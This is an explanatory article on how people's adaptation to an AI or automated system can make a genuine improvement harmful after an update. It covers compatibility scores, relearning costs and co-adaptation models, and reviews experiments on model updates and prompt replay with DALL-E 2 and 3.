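# Human co-adaptation as a hazard when AI systems are updated

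## How people adapt to a system, and what happens when it changes

Co-adaptation is the process in which a person and a system each change in response to the other. A phone keyboard adjusts to its owner's typing, and the owner learns which words the keyboard tends to get wrong. The hazard comes mainly from the person's adaptation. Someone who works with an automated system for months learns its errors and quirks and works around them. An update here means any change to the behaviour of a system already in use, whether through a retrained model, a software release or a replacement version. Even when an update corrects real faults, the person still acts on what they learned from the old version, and for a while the person and the system can do worse together than before.

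Cognitive systems engineering, a field that studies people and machines in complex work such as aviation and healthcare, treats the person and the machine as one unit. The University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, an introduction to the field, calls this unit a "joint cognitive system". Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, similarly argued that pilots and cockpit automation have to coordinate as a team. The shorter term "joint system" means the person and the machine together, judged by the outcome they produce.

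Researchers have paid fairly little attention to how joint human-AI systems change over time. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviewed 50 works and found that 23 used single-shot designs, in which neither the person nor the AI adapts. Another 12 documented people adapting to the AI, 8 the AI adapting to people, and 7 adaptation in both directions.

### An invented example

Suppose a car has a lane-keeping aid, software that steers gently to hold the car in the middle of its lane. The aid has a fault and holds the car 20 cm to the right of centre. The driver notices this in her first week and learns to steer 20 cm to the left. After a month, the car runs down the middle of the lane and she no longer thinks about the correction.

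If distances to the right of centre are positive, the car's position in centimetres is the aid's offset plus the driver's correction: 20 − 20 = 0. The manufacturer then removes the fault in an overnight update. The next morning the driver still corrects by 20 cm, so the position is 0 − 20 = −20 and the car runs 20 cm left of centre, towards oncoming traffic in a country that drives on the right.

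The update cut the aid's own error from 20 cm to zero but increased the combined error of driver and aid by 20 cm. A test of the aid alone would show only the improvement. So would a test with drivers who had never used the old version, because they have no correction to unlearn and stay in the centre from the first day.

Her trouble is temporary. If she corrects half of the remaining error on each drive, the car is 20 cm out on the first drive, then 10, then 5, and just over 1 cm by the fifth. The relearning period is the time after an update when people still act on what they learned from the old version. Any harm happens during this period.

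Software engineers know of a similar problem that involves no human adaptation. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, describe a model that takes a miscalibrated signal from another system as input. Because the model has been fitted to the miscalibration, a silent update that corrects the signal disrupts the model. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, note that if engineers have tuned a later component in a chain to suppress an earlier one's mistakes, fixing the earlier one can produce new failures. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call such changes "self-defeating improvements".

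Engineers can retrain the later component and test the whole chain before release, although Wu and colleagues warn that retraining does not always fix the problem. But nobody can retrain a million drivers overnight. Sculley and colleagues call programs that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge "undeclared consumers". The driver with her 20 cm correction is in much the same position, since the manufacturer probably doesn't know she is making it.

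### Four things people learn

People learn when to trust a system, when to check it, and how to compensate for its known faults. They also form automatic habits in how they move and where they look, and they write some of their adjustments down. These adaptations differ in how they persist after an update and in how hard they are to change.

How much a person trusts and checks a system depends on their mental model, their working idea of what the system does and when it fails. A good mental model matches the error boundary, the line between the inputs the system handles correctly and those it gets wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will be readmitted after they leave hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust its predictions for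 elderly patients. The developer then deploys a version that is 98% accurate overall but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

Some added numbers show how this can go wrong. Out of 1,000 patients the old version misjudges 50 and the new one 20. Assume that the old version's 50 errors all concerned younger patients, whose cases the doctor checks and puts right. Then none of them affected a decision. If the new version's 20 errors all concern elderly patients, whose cases she does not check, all 20 get through. Each of them is a new error, a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. (Engineers summarise these with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.)

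This kind of learning persists after an update because a user who trusts a prediction doesn't check it, and so misses the evidence that would correct her belief. When the doctor needlessly checks a prediction about a younger patient, she sees that the software was right and will eventually check less, but when she accepts a wrong prediction about an elderly patient, she sees no error until the outcome arrives. Her belief is easy to put into words, and she can revise it quickly if someone tells her which patients the change affects, but an announcement that accuracy has risen to 98% would not help her.

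In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See use "functional specificity" for how far a person's trust distinguishes between a system's functions and modes, and "resolution" for how precisely that trust tracks differences in capability. Both are useful while the system stays the same. But when the error boundary moves, a user with very specific trust has more detail to get wrong than a user who checks everything.

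A compensation is an action a person has learned to take to offset a known fault in the system. The driver's steering is one, and so is adding ten minutes to every arrival time from a route planner that always predicts arrivals too early. A compensation survives the update partly because it worked well. The driver's steering kept the car in the centre, so she had no reminder of the fault on an ordinary drive and has no sign now that it has gone. While the steering is still deliberate, though, she can drop it as soon as she knows about the change. In *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning*, a review of how people learn movements, Tsay, Kim and colleagues (2024) class such actions as explicit strategies, which are flexible plans that a person can report or carries out on purpose.

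Strategies do not always stay deliberate. Tsay and colleagues note that once a strategy has settled fully into long-term memory, people may no longer be able to describe or control it. Other adjustments are automatic from the start. *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* gives the example of a skipper who consciously decides how to set the sails, but holds the heading by responding unconsciously to small changes of tension in the rope. Automatic adjustment is slower than conscious adjustment, and instructions do not simply switch it off. It shows up as an "aftereffect", in which a person keeps moving in the adapted way after the disturbance has gone, believing the movement is straight, even when told to drop any strategy and aim straight at the target.

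So a message on the dashboard could stop the driver's deliberate steering but leave some of her habit of pulling the wheel. Only practice with the new version removes that habit. Psychologists call it negative transfer when a skill learned on one device causes errors on a changed or similar one. The idea also applies to screens and menus. *The cognitive costs of upgrades* uses negative transfer and procedural memory, the memory for how to do things, to explain why interface changes demand effort from users.

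Some adaptations exist in writing, outside any one person's memory. Woods and Sarter report that individual pilots, training departments and airlines work out ways to get the job done despite clumsy automation, and that some of these become policies, procedures and step-by-step recipes. They paraphrase training managers as saying, "We've handled that problem with a policy." Users of AI models do something similar with prompts, the written instructions that steer a model. Changing a prompt to suit how a particular model behaves is called prompt adaptation. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) points out that many prompt libraries present prompts as reusable, and asks whether they carry over from one model version to the next.

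*Prompt Migration* (2025) quotes a warning in OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1 that prompts tuned for other models might not work immediately, because the new model follows instructions more closely and infers less of what they leave unstated. For example, a user whose old model kept writing long answers might have added "one sentence only, no exceptions" to a prompt to get a short paragraph, but a model that follows instructions more closely will return one sentence.

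Text like this does not fade the way a habit does. It also reaches people who never encountered the original fault and cannot tell which lines of a checklist serve a lasting purpose and which were added because of a quirk in a version long since replaced. An outdated line takes a minute to change, but it may be hard to find unless whoever wrote it also recorded the reason.

### Problems that look similar

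An update can also do harm because the new version is worse for everyone. Giving both versions to people who have used neither would show whether it is. In both the lane-keeping example and the doctor's example, these newcomers do better with the new version. A newcomer who accepted every prediction would let through 50 errors with the doctor's old software and 20 with the new, while the experienced doctor went from none to 20. When an update helps newcomers but harms experienced users, the likely cause is that the experienced users had adapted to the old version.

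This hazard also differs from a software bug, which makes a system behave in a way its developers did not intend. The corrected lane-keeping aid does what its developers intended, so there is no faulty code to fix. Woods and Sarter describe designers who responded to reports of trouble between crews and automation by saying that the system had "performed as designed". That can be true even when the people and the automation work badly together. Restoring the old version might fix a bug, but here its effect depends on timing. It would help the driver on the first morning, but a month later, when she has relearned, it would put her 20 cm to the right.

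People most often confuse this problem with general over-reliance on automation. Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance "misuse" and link it to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do. Both can occur without an update. The driver does not over-rely on her lane-keeping aid; if anything, she intervenes too much. The doctor does overtrust the new software on elderly patients, but her trust was right until the software changed. If she had followed general advice to be more sceptical of computers, she would have worked more slowly for a year and still not known which patients to look at.

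### What has to be true for the hazard to matter

A good update can therefore do harm. Whether it does much harm depends on four conditions that vary widely between settings. Later sections test these conditions against experiments, accident reports and product histories.

An update poses this hazard only if people have adapted to the old version. A driver who never noticed the 20 cm, or who noticed and put up with it, has nothing to unlearn, and the update only helps her. To adapt, people need time with the old version and a fault regular enough to learn. They can't adapt much to a fault that comes and goes at random.

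The change must also be hard to notice, unlike a redesigned control panel. A carmaker can deliver an over-the-air update, a change to a vehicle's software sent remotely, while the car is in a garage, and everything the driver can see and touch may seem the same in the morning. This hazard is related to an older idea from aviation called automation surprise, in which an automated system does something its operator did not expect. Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, names two main causes, inadequate mental models and inadequate information about the state of the automation. Woods and Sarter see the greatest potential for surprise when a system acts without an immediately preceding command, the user's mental model has gaps, and feedback about what the system is doing and will do next is weak. An unannounced update can create a gap in a mental model that previously had none.

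For an update to be hazardous, the mistakes people make while relearning the system must also be able to cause serious harm. Ten slightly clumsy emails from an AI assistant are only a nuisance while the user adjusts, but a relearning period of the same length matters far more if a single mistake can injure someone.

Finally, feedback must be slow or weak, because feedback ends the relearning period. The lane-keeping example is mild in this respect, because the driver can see the lane markings and will probably notice within minutes that the car sits too far left. On a wide, empty road, the 20 cm also does no harm. The doctor gets slower and weaker feedback. A patient she wrongly leaves out of the support programme may return to hospital three weeks later, possibly to a different hospital, and one readmission among many gives her no particular reason to suspect that the software has changed.

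## Formal models: why a better system can lower joint performance

Bansal and colleagues, who devised the example of the doctor and her readmission software, also defined what an update must do to leave her no worse off. In their notation, x is an input, such as one patient's record. The old version recommends the action h₁(x), and the new version recommends h₂(x). A(x, u) is true when u is the right action for x. The user's mental model is a function m(x), which is true when she trusts the system on x and false when she doesn't.

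An update is locally compatible with this user if, for every x,

m(x) and A(x, h₁(x)) together imply A(x, h₂(x)).

In words, wherever she trusts the system and the old version was right, the new version is right too. A globally compatible update meets a stricter condition that does not mention the user at all. For every x,

A(x, h₁(x)) implies A(x, h₂(x)).

The new version then gets right everything the old one got right, which makes it locally compatible with every possible user. Few updates to a learned model will manage this, so the compatibility score measures how close an update comes:

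C(h₁, h₂) = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version gets right).

The update to the doctor's software is not locally compatible with her, because it makes errors on the elderly patients for whom she trusts the software's predictions. Of the 1,000 patients in the earlier example, the old version was right about 950 and the new one gets 20 of those wrong, so its score is still high, at 930/950, or 98%.

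Now suppose the 20 errors had fallen on younger patients whom the old version judged correctly. The score would again be 930/950, but the doctor checks those predictions, so the errors would not lead to wrong decisions. The score counts every new error equally, whether or not anyone checks for it. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, start from the related point that an update can improve a system and still hurt its performance for individual users. They try to improve the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy through personalisation.

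### What relearning costs

The harm from an incompatible update depends on the penalty for mistakes and how long people take to relearn. In the following illustration, the error patterns are invented, but the payments come from Bansal and colleagues' user experiment. A user gains 4 cents for accepting a right answer, loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and gets nothing for doing the task herself, which she always does correctly.

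Suppose the old version is 80% accurate and the user knows which 20 cases in every 100 it gets wrong. She does those herself and accepts the other 80, earning 80 × $0.04 = $3.20.

The developer then releases an 85% accurate version whose 15 errors all fall among the 80 cases she trusts. She carries on as before, accepting 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns 65 × $0.04 − 15 × $0.16 = $0.20. She also still does by hand the 20 cases that the software now gets right. Once she learns the new error boundary, she accepts 85 right answers and earns $3.40. The compatibility score is 65/80, or about 81%.

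A beginner who accepted every answer would earn nothing with the old version, because the gains and losses cancel, and $1.00 with the new one. So until the experienced user relearns when to trust the software, she earns less with the new version than the beginner does.

Compared with using the old version, she loses $3.00 per 100 cases before relearning and gains $0.20 per 100 cases afterwards. She therefore needs 15 later cases to recover the loss from each case she handles before relearning. If relearning takes her 40 cases, she needs another 600 to break even. If another update changes where the system makes errors before then, she starts losing money again before she has recovered the first loss.

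Suppose instead that the new version's 15 errors all fall among the 20 cases she already does herself. The compatibility score is then 80/80. She earns $3.20 per 100 cases from the first day, and $3.40 once she notices that five of those 20 cases no longer need her, so she has no early loss to make up. Between these extremes, each new error per 100 cases turns a 4-cent gain into a 16-cent loss, a difference of 20 cents. The higher accuracy eventually earns her an extra 20 cents per 100 cases. With these payments, if there were five new errors per 100 cases, she would need five later cases to make up the loss from each early one.

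The result depends on how much a mistake costs. If accepting a wrong answer cost 4 cents instead of 16, the number of later cases would fall from 15 to 6. If it cost $1, the number would rise to 78. An update that is only a nuisance in an office could therefore cause a serious loss in a hospital.

A score of 81% is not unusually low. Bansal and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Accuracy improved each time, but the compatibility scores ranged from only 40% to 76%. A model trained on 200 examples is a weak starting point, though, and a mature product may well change less between versions.

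### When people choose what to ask

The payoff calculation holds the 100 cases fixed, but people who use a general AI model choose which tasks to give it, partly based on its earlier answers. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) models this with two probability rules. One gives the chance of each possible prompt after the model's last response, and the other gives the chance of each possible response to that prompt.

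In Li's worked example, 100 people use an old model and 100 use a new one. Everyone first asks for a routine email. Both models produce a usable draft 90% of the time, but the new model's draft is excellent 80% of the time and the old model's only 10%. People who get an excellent draft then ask for a difficult email, people who get a merely usable one ask for another routine email, and the rest stop. The old model succeeds with 30% of difficult emails and the new one with 70%.

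In the second round, the old model therefore receives 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, while the new model receives 10 routine and 80 difficult. The new model has a lower overall success rate, 72.2% compared with 83.3% for the old model, even though it is at least as good at both kinds of email.

Li splits such a gap into a performance effect and a composition effect. On the old model's mix of requests, the new model's success rate would be 4.4 percentage points higher than the old model's. The shift towards harder requests lowers its success rate by 15.6 points, so overall it is 11.1 points behind (the figures are rounded). Nobody is worse off here, since the new model writes 56 difficult emails successfully and the old one writes 3. But a company that compared their overall success rates in a live trial would keep the old model.

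The same framework shows how an improvement can go unused. People who have learned that the old model is bad at a task stop using it for that task. If an update improves only that task, a live test shows almost no benefit until they try again. The user in the payoff illustration could discover that the software's answers had improved because she still saw them for the 20 cases she did by hand, but someone who never asks gets no such evidence.

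### When the machine learns too

Some systems also adapt to their users. In a brain-computer interface, a decoder turns brain signals into movements of a cursor or prosthesis. Engineers can let the decoder retrain itself while the user is still learning to control it, hoping the two will improve together. In *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) asked whether a decoder that retrains in this way can outperform a fixed one.

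They describe the user and the decoder with two equations:

yₜ = A xₜ + noise

x̂ₜ = F yₜ + G x̂ₜ₋₁

Here xₜ is the position the user intends at time t, and yₜ is the set of recorded brain signals. The matrix A, the encoder, describes how the user turns intentions into signals. The decoder's estimate of the intended position is x̂ₜ. F sets how much weight the decoder gives each signal, and G sets how much of the previous estimate it carries over, which smooths the movement. The aim is to minimize the average squared difference between x̂ₜ and xₜ. A penalty rules out encoders that would need unrealistically strong signals or patterns of activity too far from the user's natural ones.

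In these terms, co-adaptation is a search for the smallest error that alternates between the user improving A while F and G stay fixed and the decoder improving F and G while A stays fixed. If engineers can calculate the minimum error beforehand, they can install the matching F and G on the first day and leave the user to learn the matching A. Co-adaptation cannot beat this combination of the best fixed decoder and optimal learning by the user, because no search can find an error below the minimum.

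The logic is simple but requires strong assumptions. Engineers must be able to solve the optimisation problem, and must know what the user is trying to achieve and which signal patterns the user can learn. The worked version also assumes linear encoding, known noise and a user motivated to reduce the same squared error. Merel and colleagues reply that adaptive decoders depend on the same assumptions implicitly.

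They tested the idea on four able-bodied people. A Kinect camera tracked each person's hands, and a computer turned the movements into noisy simulated brain signals that moved a cursor along a line. The clearest signals came from unnatural movements, such as raising and lowering the hands to move the cursor sideways. People generally hit targets faster with a pre-computed decoder that relied on these movements than with one fitted to their natural movements. The experiment shows that people can learn an unfamiliar decoder within minutes, but both decoders were fixed, so it did not compare the pre-computed decoder with an adaptive one.

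In this framework, a new decoder can raise the expected error on the day of release only if it is not optimal for the user's current A. A decoder that is optimal for somebody else's A can raise the error until the user learns to match it. For example, the overnight correction to the lane-keeping aid suited a driver who steers straight, but the car's owner had stopped doing so.

*A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces* describes a different limit on co-adaptation. The gains from co-adaptation shrink towards zero as the information about the user's intentions approaches the capacity of the recording channel. But this "law" applies under "effective learning conditions", in which each round of learning on average leaves the user and interface no worse off, and an incompatible update breaks that condition.

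### How learning rates cause overshoot

The existence of a best pairing does not guarantee that two learners will reach it. They can overcorrect because each responds to an error that the other is also correcting. The lane-keeping example shows how, if the aid now learns as well. Let a be the aid's offset in centimetres and d the driver's correction, so that the car is e = a + d from the centre of the lane. After each drive, both adjust:

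new d = d − αe

new a = a − βe

The driver's learning rate is α and the aid's is β. Adding the two lines gives

new e = (1 − α − β)e.

The error shrinks only if α + β lies between 0 and 2. If the sum is above 1, the car overshoots and changes sides after every drive. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.8, it goes from 20 cm right of centre to 6 cm left, then to about 2 cm right, and settles towards the centre. If both rates are 1, either learner alone would remove the whole error after one drive, but together they send the car from 20 cm right to 20 cm left and back indefinitely, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction. If the sum is above 2, the swings grow.

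Old data make the overshoot worse. Suppose the aid learns from logs and responds to the error from one drive earlier. With the same rates of 0.5 and 0.8, and an error of 20 cm to the right on the last two drives, the car moves to 6 cm left and then 19 cm left. Two drives later it is 13 cm to the right. Slowing the aid down reduces the overshoot but also delays the correction. Merel and colleagues describe a related tradeoff for adaptive decoders, which can either wait for enough data and lag behind the user or update quickly and respond to noise.

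Müller, Vidaurre and colleagues (2017), in *A mathematical model for the two-learners problem*, simulated a person and a machine as two linear learners with a shared measure of error. At some settings, the pair stopped improving or fell out of sync. Intermediate learning rates for the machine worked best, largely regardless of the person's rate, and an experiment in which people controlled a distorted cursor gave the same result. This is encouraging for designers because they can set the machine's learning rate but not the user's.

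The two learners can respond to different signals. In *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, the user learns from rewards while the interface tracks patterns in the user's movements, and the two have separate learning rates.

Good joint performance can also hide errors that cause trouble when the system is next updated. If both rates in the lane-keeping example are 0.5, the car is back in the centre after one drive. But the aid still pulls 10 cm to the right and the driver still steers 10 cm to the left. Because the joint error is now zero, neither adapts further. If an engineer later corrects the aid's remaining error, the car will move 10 cm left of centre.

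### Games between people and machines

The driver and the aid both want the car in the middle of the lane, but game theory also covers pairs whose aims differ. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own action. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side acts first, knowing how the other will respond.

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, had 20 people move a cursor to keep a bar on a screen as short as possible. The height of the bar showed the person's cost, which depended on the cursor position h and on a hidden machine action m. The machine had a cost of its own and repeatedly adjusted its action by the rule

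new m = m − α(m − h).

With α = 0, the machine's action stayed at −0.2, and with α = 1, the machine copied the person. The researchers tried seven rates in random order. People settled near h = −0.2, the Nash equilibrium, at the slowest rate and near +0.2, the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader, at the fastest. Putting these positions into the paper's cost formula gives the person a cost of 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium and 0.080 at the Stackelberg equilibrium.

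The faster machine helped in this case, but changing its learning rate alone moved people's best action from one side of the screen to the other. A developer who changed only that rate could truthfully say that the system's goal was the same, and users would still have to relearn what to do.

In another experiment, with 20 different people, the machine varied how it responded to the cursor and shifted towards responses that lowered its own cost. This moved the pair from the Stackelberg equilibrium towards the machine's optimum, where the person's cost is 0.096 by the same formula. People made the best available choice at each stage but ended up slightly worse off.

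If the machine's goal is to minimise the person's cost, the same kind of probing can help. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) describes a game in which both sides share a cost that only the person can see. The machine starts with a guess about the best pair of actions. It changes how it responds to the person, observes what the person does and revises the guess. In the simplest version, the equations predict that the machine's error halves with each round after the first. Across four versions of the game with 140 online participants, the guesses converged on the optimum over ten rounds.

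The main limitation, which Isa and colleagues acknowledge, is that the experimenters chose the cost and displayed it continuously. Someone walking in a powered exoskeleton has no such display. *Human Machine Co-Adaptation Model and Its Convergence Analysis* (2025) gives conditions under which the person and machine in robot-assisted rehabilitation converge on a single best equilibrium. The supporting evidence comes from numerical experiments.

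### What the models leave out

These models leave out most of what makes habits hard to break. In the games, people found their best response within trials of 10 to 40 seconds, and Li's main results assume that a user's next prompt depends only on the last response. A driver with a month of practice is influenced by much more of her past experience. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* (Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn, 2023) reviews experiments in which researchers altered a working decoder. Users adapted to some changes in tens to hundreds of trials and needed several days for others, and aftereffects appeared when the researchers removed a change. A single learning rate like α cannot represent both the fast and the slow adaptation.

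The models also assume that people can see how well they are doing. The participants in the games watched their cost change continuously, and the user in the payoff illustration can learn only if she finds out which answers were wrong. If she learned the outcome of one case in ten, she might need roughly ten times as many cases to relearn, or 400 instead of 40. Each would still take 15 later cases to offset, so she would break even after 6,000 later cases instead of 600.

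Checking answers directly can protect users from losses when a system is updated. In Bansal and colleagues' definitions, the user decides whether to trust an answer based on the kind of case it concerns. But a programmer can run a piece of code, and a translator can compare a sentence with the original. Suppose the user in the illustration checks every answer, at 1 cent each. She earns $2.20 per 100 cases with the old version and $2.40 with the new one, from the first day and wherever the errors fall. However, with the old version she earns $1.00 less per 100 cases than a user who knew its errors. The doctor cannot do this, because no quick check will tell her whether a patient will be readmitted.

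## Experiments on people working with AI models that change

The doctor with the readmission software is a hypothetical example. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested whether real people do worse when a more accurate AI makes unfamiliar mistakes. They gave participants an AI partner and replaced it halfway through the task.

Participants worked on a simulated assembly line. In each of 150 rounds, they could accept the AI's recommendation or do the work themselves, with the same 4-cent gains and 16-cent losses as in the earlier payoff illustration. The AI was right 80% of the time, and participants could learn where it went wrong. At round 75, the researchers switched to a version that was right 85% of the time. For one group, the new version had the same error boundary as the old one. For another, the boundary was different but compatible. For a third, it was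 incompatible, so the AI now failed on items where participants had learned to trust it.

The researchers then extended the trend from the early rounds to estimate how people would have scored without an update. The group that received the incompatible update scored below this estimate, even though their AI had improved. Compatible updates let people benefit from the extra accuracy, as Microsoft's account of the experiment, *Creating better AI partners*, also reports.

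The payments made a loss very likely. Over the last 75 rounds, a participant who knew every error would earn $2.40 with the old version (75 × 0.80 × $0.04) and $2.55 with the new one. The update was therefore worth at most 15 cents to her, and accepting a single wrong answer cost 16 cents, so one mistake while relearning was enough to put her behind. The experiment is good evidence that the loss happens to real people, but it provides little evidence about how large the loss would be where the penalty for mistakes is smaller.

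Bansal and colleagues designed the task so that nobody could become an expert in it and the only useful thing to learn was when to trust the AI. If participants could have learned to judge the items themselves, their scores would have risen with practice whatever the AI did, and quick learners would have needed the AI less than slow ones.

The participants had no way to recognize an odd answer, which makes the result cleaner but removes a protection that professionals have. A doctor who sees an odd prediction about an elderly patient may doubt it because she knows medicine. The experiment may therefore exaggerate the harm to experts. Microsoft said the test platform was at an early phase and planned to extend it to users with varying expertise.

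The experiment also had no group of newcomers who started with the incompatible version, so it cannot show whether the new errors were simply harder to learn.

### When only the explanations change

An update can also change the reasons an AI gives for its answers. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) tested the effect of this change alone. Participants judged 15 cases with one model, were told of an update, and then judged 15 more. In the second half, everyone saw the same cases and AI answers, and only the explanations differed between groups. Each explanation highlighted the two facts that had contributed most to the answer. Depending on the group, the new pair matched the pair the old model would have highlighted always, about half the time, or almost never.

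In one experiment, 361 people decided whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most of them knew little about. In two more, 394 and 412 people predicted whether a borrower would default on a loan, a subject on which people had opinions. An earlier survey of 184 people had found that they considered income, credit score and loan size relevant, and the month of the loan and the borrower's home state irrelevant. After the update, the explanations went from silly to sensible for one set of participants and from sensible to silly for the other.

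Wang and Yin found no reliable effect in any of the three experiments on how often people's final decisions matched the AI's. In the loan task, however, satisfaction with the model rose by 0.38 standard deviations when the explanations became much more sensible and fell by 0.39 when they became much less so, compared with people whose explanations stayed the same. Trust rose by 0.27 and fell by 0.20 in the same two cases, although both 95% intervals just reached zero. Among people who had understood the old model well, trust rose or fell by about half a standard deviation. In the mushroom task, neither trust nor satisfaction changed reliably.

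Wang and Yin found no effect on behaviour, even under conditions that should have made one easier to detect. They showed people the same three patterns repeatedly, told them that the model had changed, and then gave one group explanations that had almost nothing in common with the old ones. They argue that the subtler changes in real products are therefore unlikely to affect how often people follow advice.

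This result has several limitations. Across the three experiments, only 330 of the 1,167 participants answered all three questions about the old model correctly, so most had little understanding of it that an update could disrupt. The result held among those who did understand it, but these subgroups had only about 100 people each, too few to rule out a modest effect. In the loan task, a secondary analysis of this subgroup did link a better fit between the explanations and participants' own knowledge to following the AI more. The researchers also never told participants which answers were right, so nobody had a strong reason to change how they responded to the AI.

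When an update changes which errors an AI makes, its explanations will often change too, and an attentive user might take that as a warning. These participants noticed that the explanations had changed, and some liked the model less for it, but they kept following its advice about as often as before. A developer who surveyed them after the update would have learned something about how they felt about the model, but very little about whether they still relied on it.

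In both tasks, people who perceived a bigger change in the explanations tended to think the model had become more accurate. Wang and Yin suspect that people expect updates to improve a product and interpret a large change as a large improvement.

### Judging whether an update helped

If people do expect improvement, they may accept an update that makes things worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this with a small game in which a program moves around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. The researchers recruited 308 people and analysed results from 280. Five times, each participant watched the program play, corrected moves they disagreed with, and received a new version that agreed better with their corrections. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the program better or worse.

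One group of 69 people simply received each new version. The others watched the old and new versions play side by side and chose which to keep. Of these, 62 watched them on the board they had just given corrections on, 76 on a random board, and 73 on the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

When an update made the program worse on average across 18 boards, people who had seen the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. People who had seen the familiar board chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The group shown the largest differences also finished the game with better programs, which scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for people who got every update automatically.

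Solomon and colleagues interpret the poor result on the familiar board as a sign that people assume updates help. That may be part of the explanation, but the board could also have misled people. In the group with automatic updates, 74% of new versions did better on the board where the person had given corrections, but only 65% did better across all the boards. Some updates therefore looked like improvements in the demonstration but were harmful elsewhere, and even a person with no bias would have accepted them.

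The demonstrations would also be harder to build for a real product. The researchers found the board with the largest difference by using a rule that scored each outcome exactly. A hospital that wanted to show its doctors the patients on whom two versions differ most could easily find the disagreements, but it might not know for weeks which version was right. It also could not rely on asking users which demonstration they preferred. People who saw the familiar board gave it higher marks for showing how their feedback had changed the program (5.06 against 4.55), even though it was much worse at exposing harmful updates.

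Solomon and colleagues claim that people keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse. They cite *Effect of model updates on user trust in AI systems*, by Zhang and colleagues, and place it on pages 379–390 of the proceedings of IUI 2020, a conference on intelligent user interfaces. The contents list in dblp, a computer science bibliography, has no paper with that title or those authors (*25th IUI 2020*, 2020). Those pages mainly contain a study of how people read charts of data over time. A similar study may exist elsewhere under another title, but unless it is found, this citation does not support the claim. Solomon and colleagues also cite a 2021 paper by Bansal and colleagues for the claim, but that paper is about explanations and team performance.

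Participants in these experiments knew about the updates or, in Bansal and colleagues' case, could discover them quickly from their losses. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) studied whether people notice that a model has changed. They ran an online experiment with face recognition software that helps identify people in historical photographs, then a diary study of the software in actual use. Participants had trouble noticing the updates, which could still affect their behaviour and performance, and they had differing theories about what had changed. The diary study matters because its participants were not doing an artificial task and had their own reasons for wanting the right answer.

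### Running old prompts on a new model

Generative AI gives researchers an unusual way to study adaptation, because much of what users learn ends up in their prompts. Researchers can save the prompts people wrote for one model and run them on another. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* calls this method "replay" and uses it in an experiment with 1,893 participants.

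In December 2023, Jahani and colleagues randomly gave people one of two image generators, DALL-E 2 or its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which. Each person saw a target picture and had at least ten attempts to reproduce it by writing prompts. The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and using another AI model to measure how similar these were to the target.

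People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on the similarity scale, or about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and the gap in length grew as they went on. Some of their advantage must therefore have come from the model and some from how they had learned to use it.

To separate the two, the researchers took the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 and ran them on DALL-E 3. Write Q(model, prompts) for the average similarity that a model achieves with a set of prompts. The gain then splits into two parts:

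model effect = Q(new, old prompts) − Q(old, old prompts)

prompting effect = Q(new, new prompts) − Q(new, old prompts)

The score for old prompts on DALL-E 3 is added in the model effect and subtracted in the prompting effect, so the two effects sum to the whole gain. The model effect was 0.0084, or 51%, and the prompting effect was 0.0079, which the abstract rounds to 49%. Jahani and colleagues also ran the replay in reverse, giving DALL-E 2 the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 3. The results fit in a small table, with old prompts on DALL-E 2 as the baseline.

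| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

The 0.0020 in the reverse replay is too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.56). The longer prompts helped only when the model was good enough to use the extra detail.

This also means the even split depends on the order of the steps. If users had changed their prompts first and then received the new model, the prompts would account for 0.0020 of the gain, or 12%, and the model for the other 88%. The paper's order makes sense for an update, since the model changes before its users do. But "half the gain comes from users" describes what people miss if they keep prompting as before, and would be wrong as a general statement about how much prompting matters.

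The estimate is also imprecise. The prompting effect has a p-value of 0.024, which implies a 95% interval of very roughly 0.001 to 0.015, so prompting's true share of the gain could be far from half in either direction.

Each participant in this experiment used only one model, so nobody experienced an update. The replay step, which involved no people, estimates what would happen if someone switched to the new model without changing their prompts, but it cannot show how long a real user would keep using the old prompts. The DALL-E 3 group had no old habits to drop. They learned what the model could do by trial and error, in a median of 22 minutes, and saw a picture after every attempt. Someone who had used DALL-E 2 every day for a year might take longer to discover that detailed prompts now produced better results.

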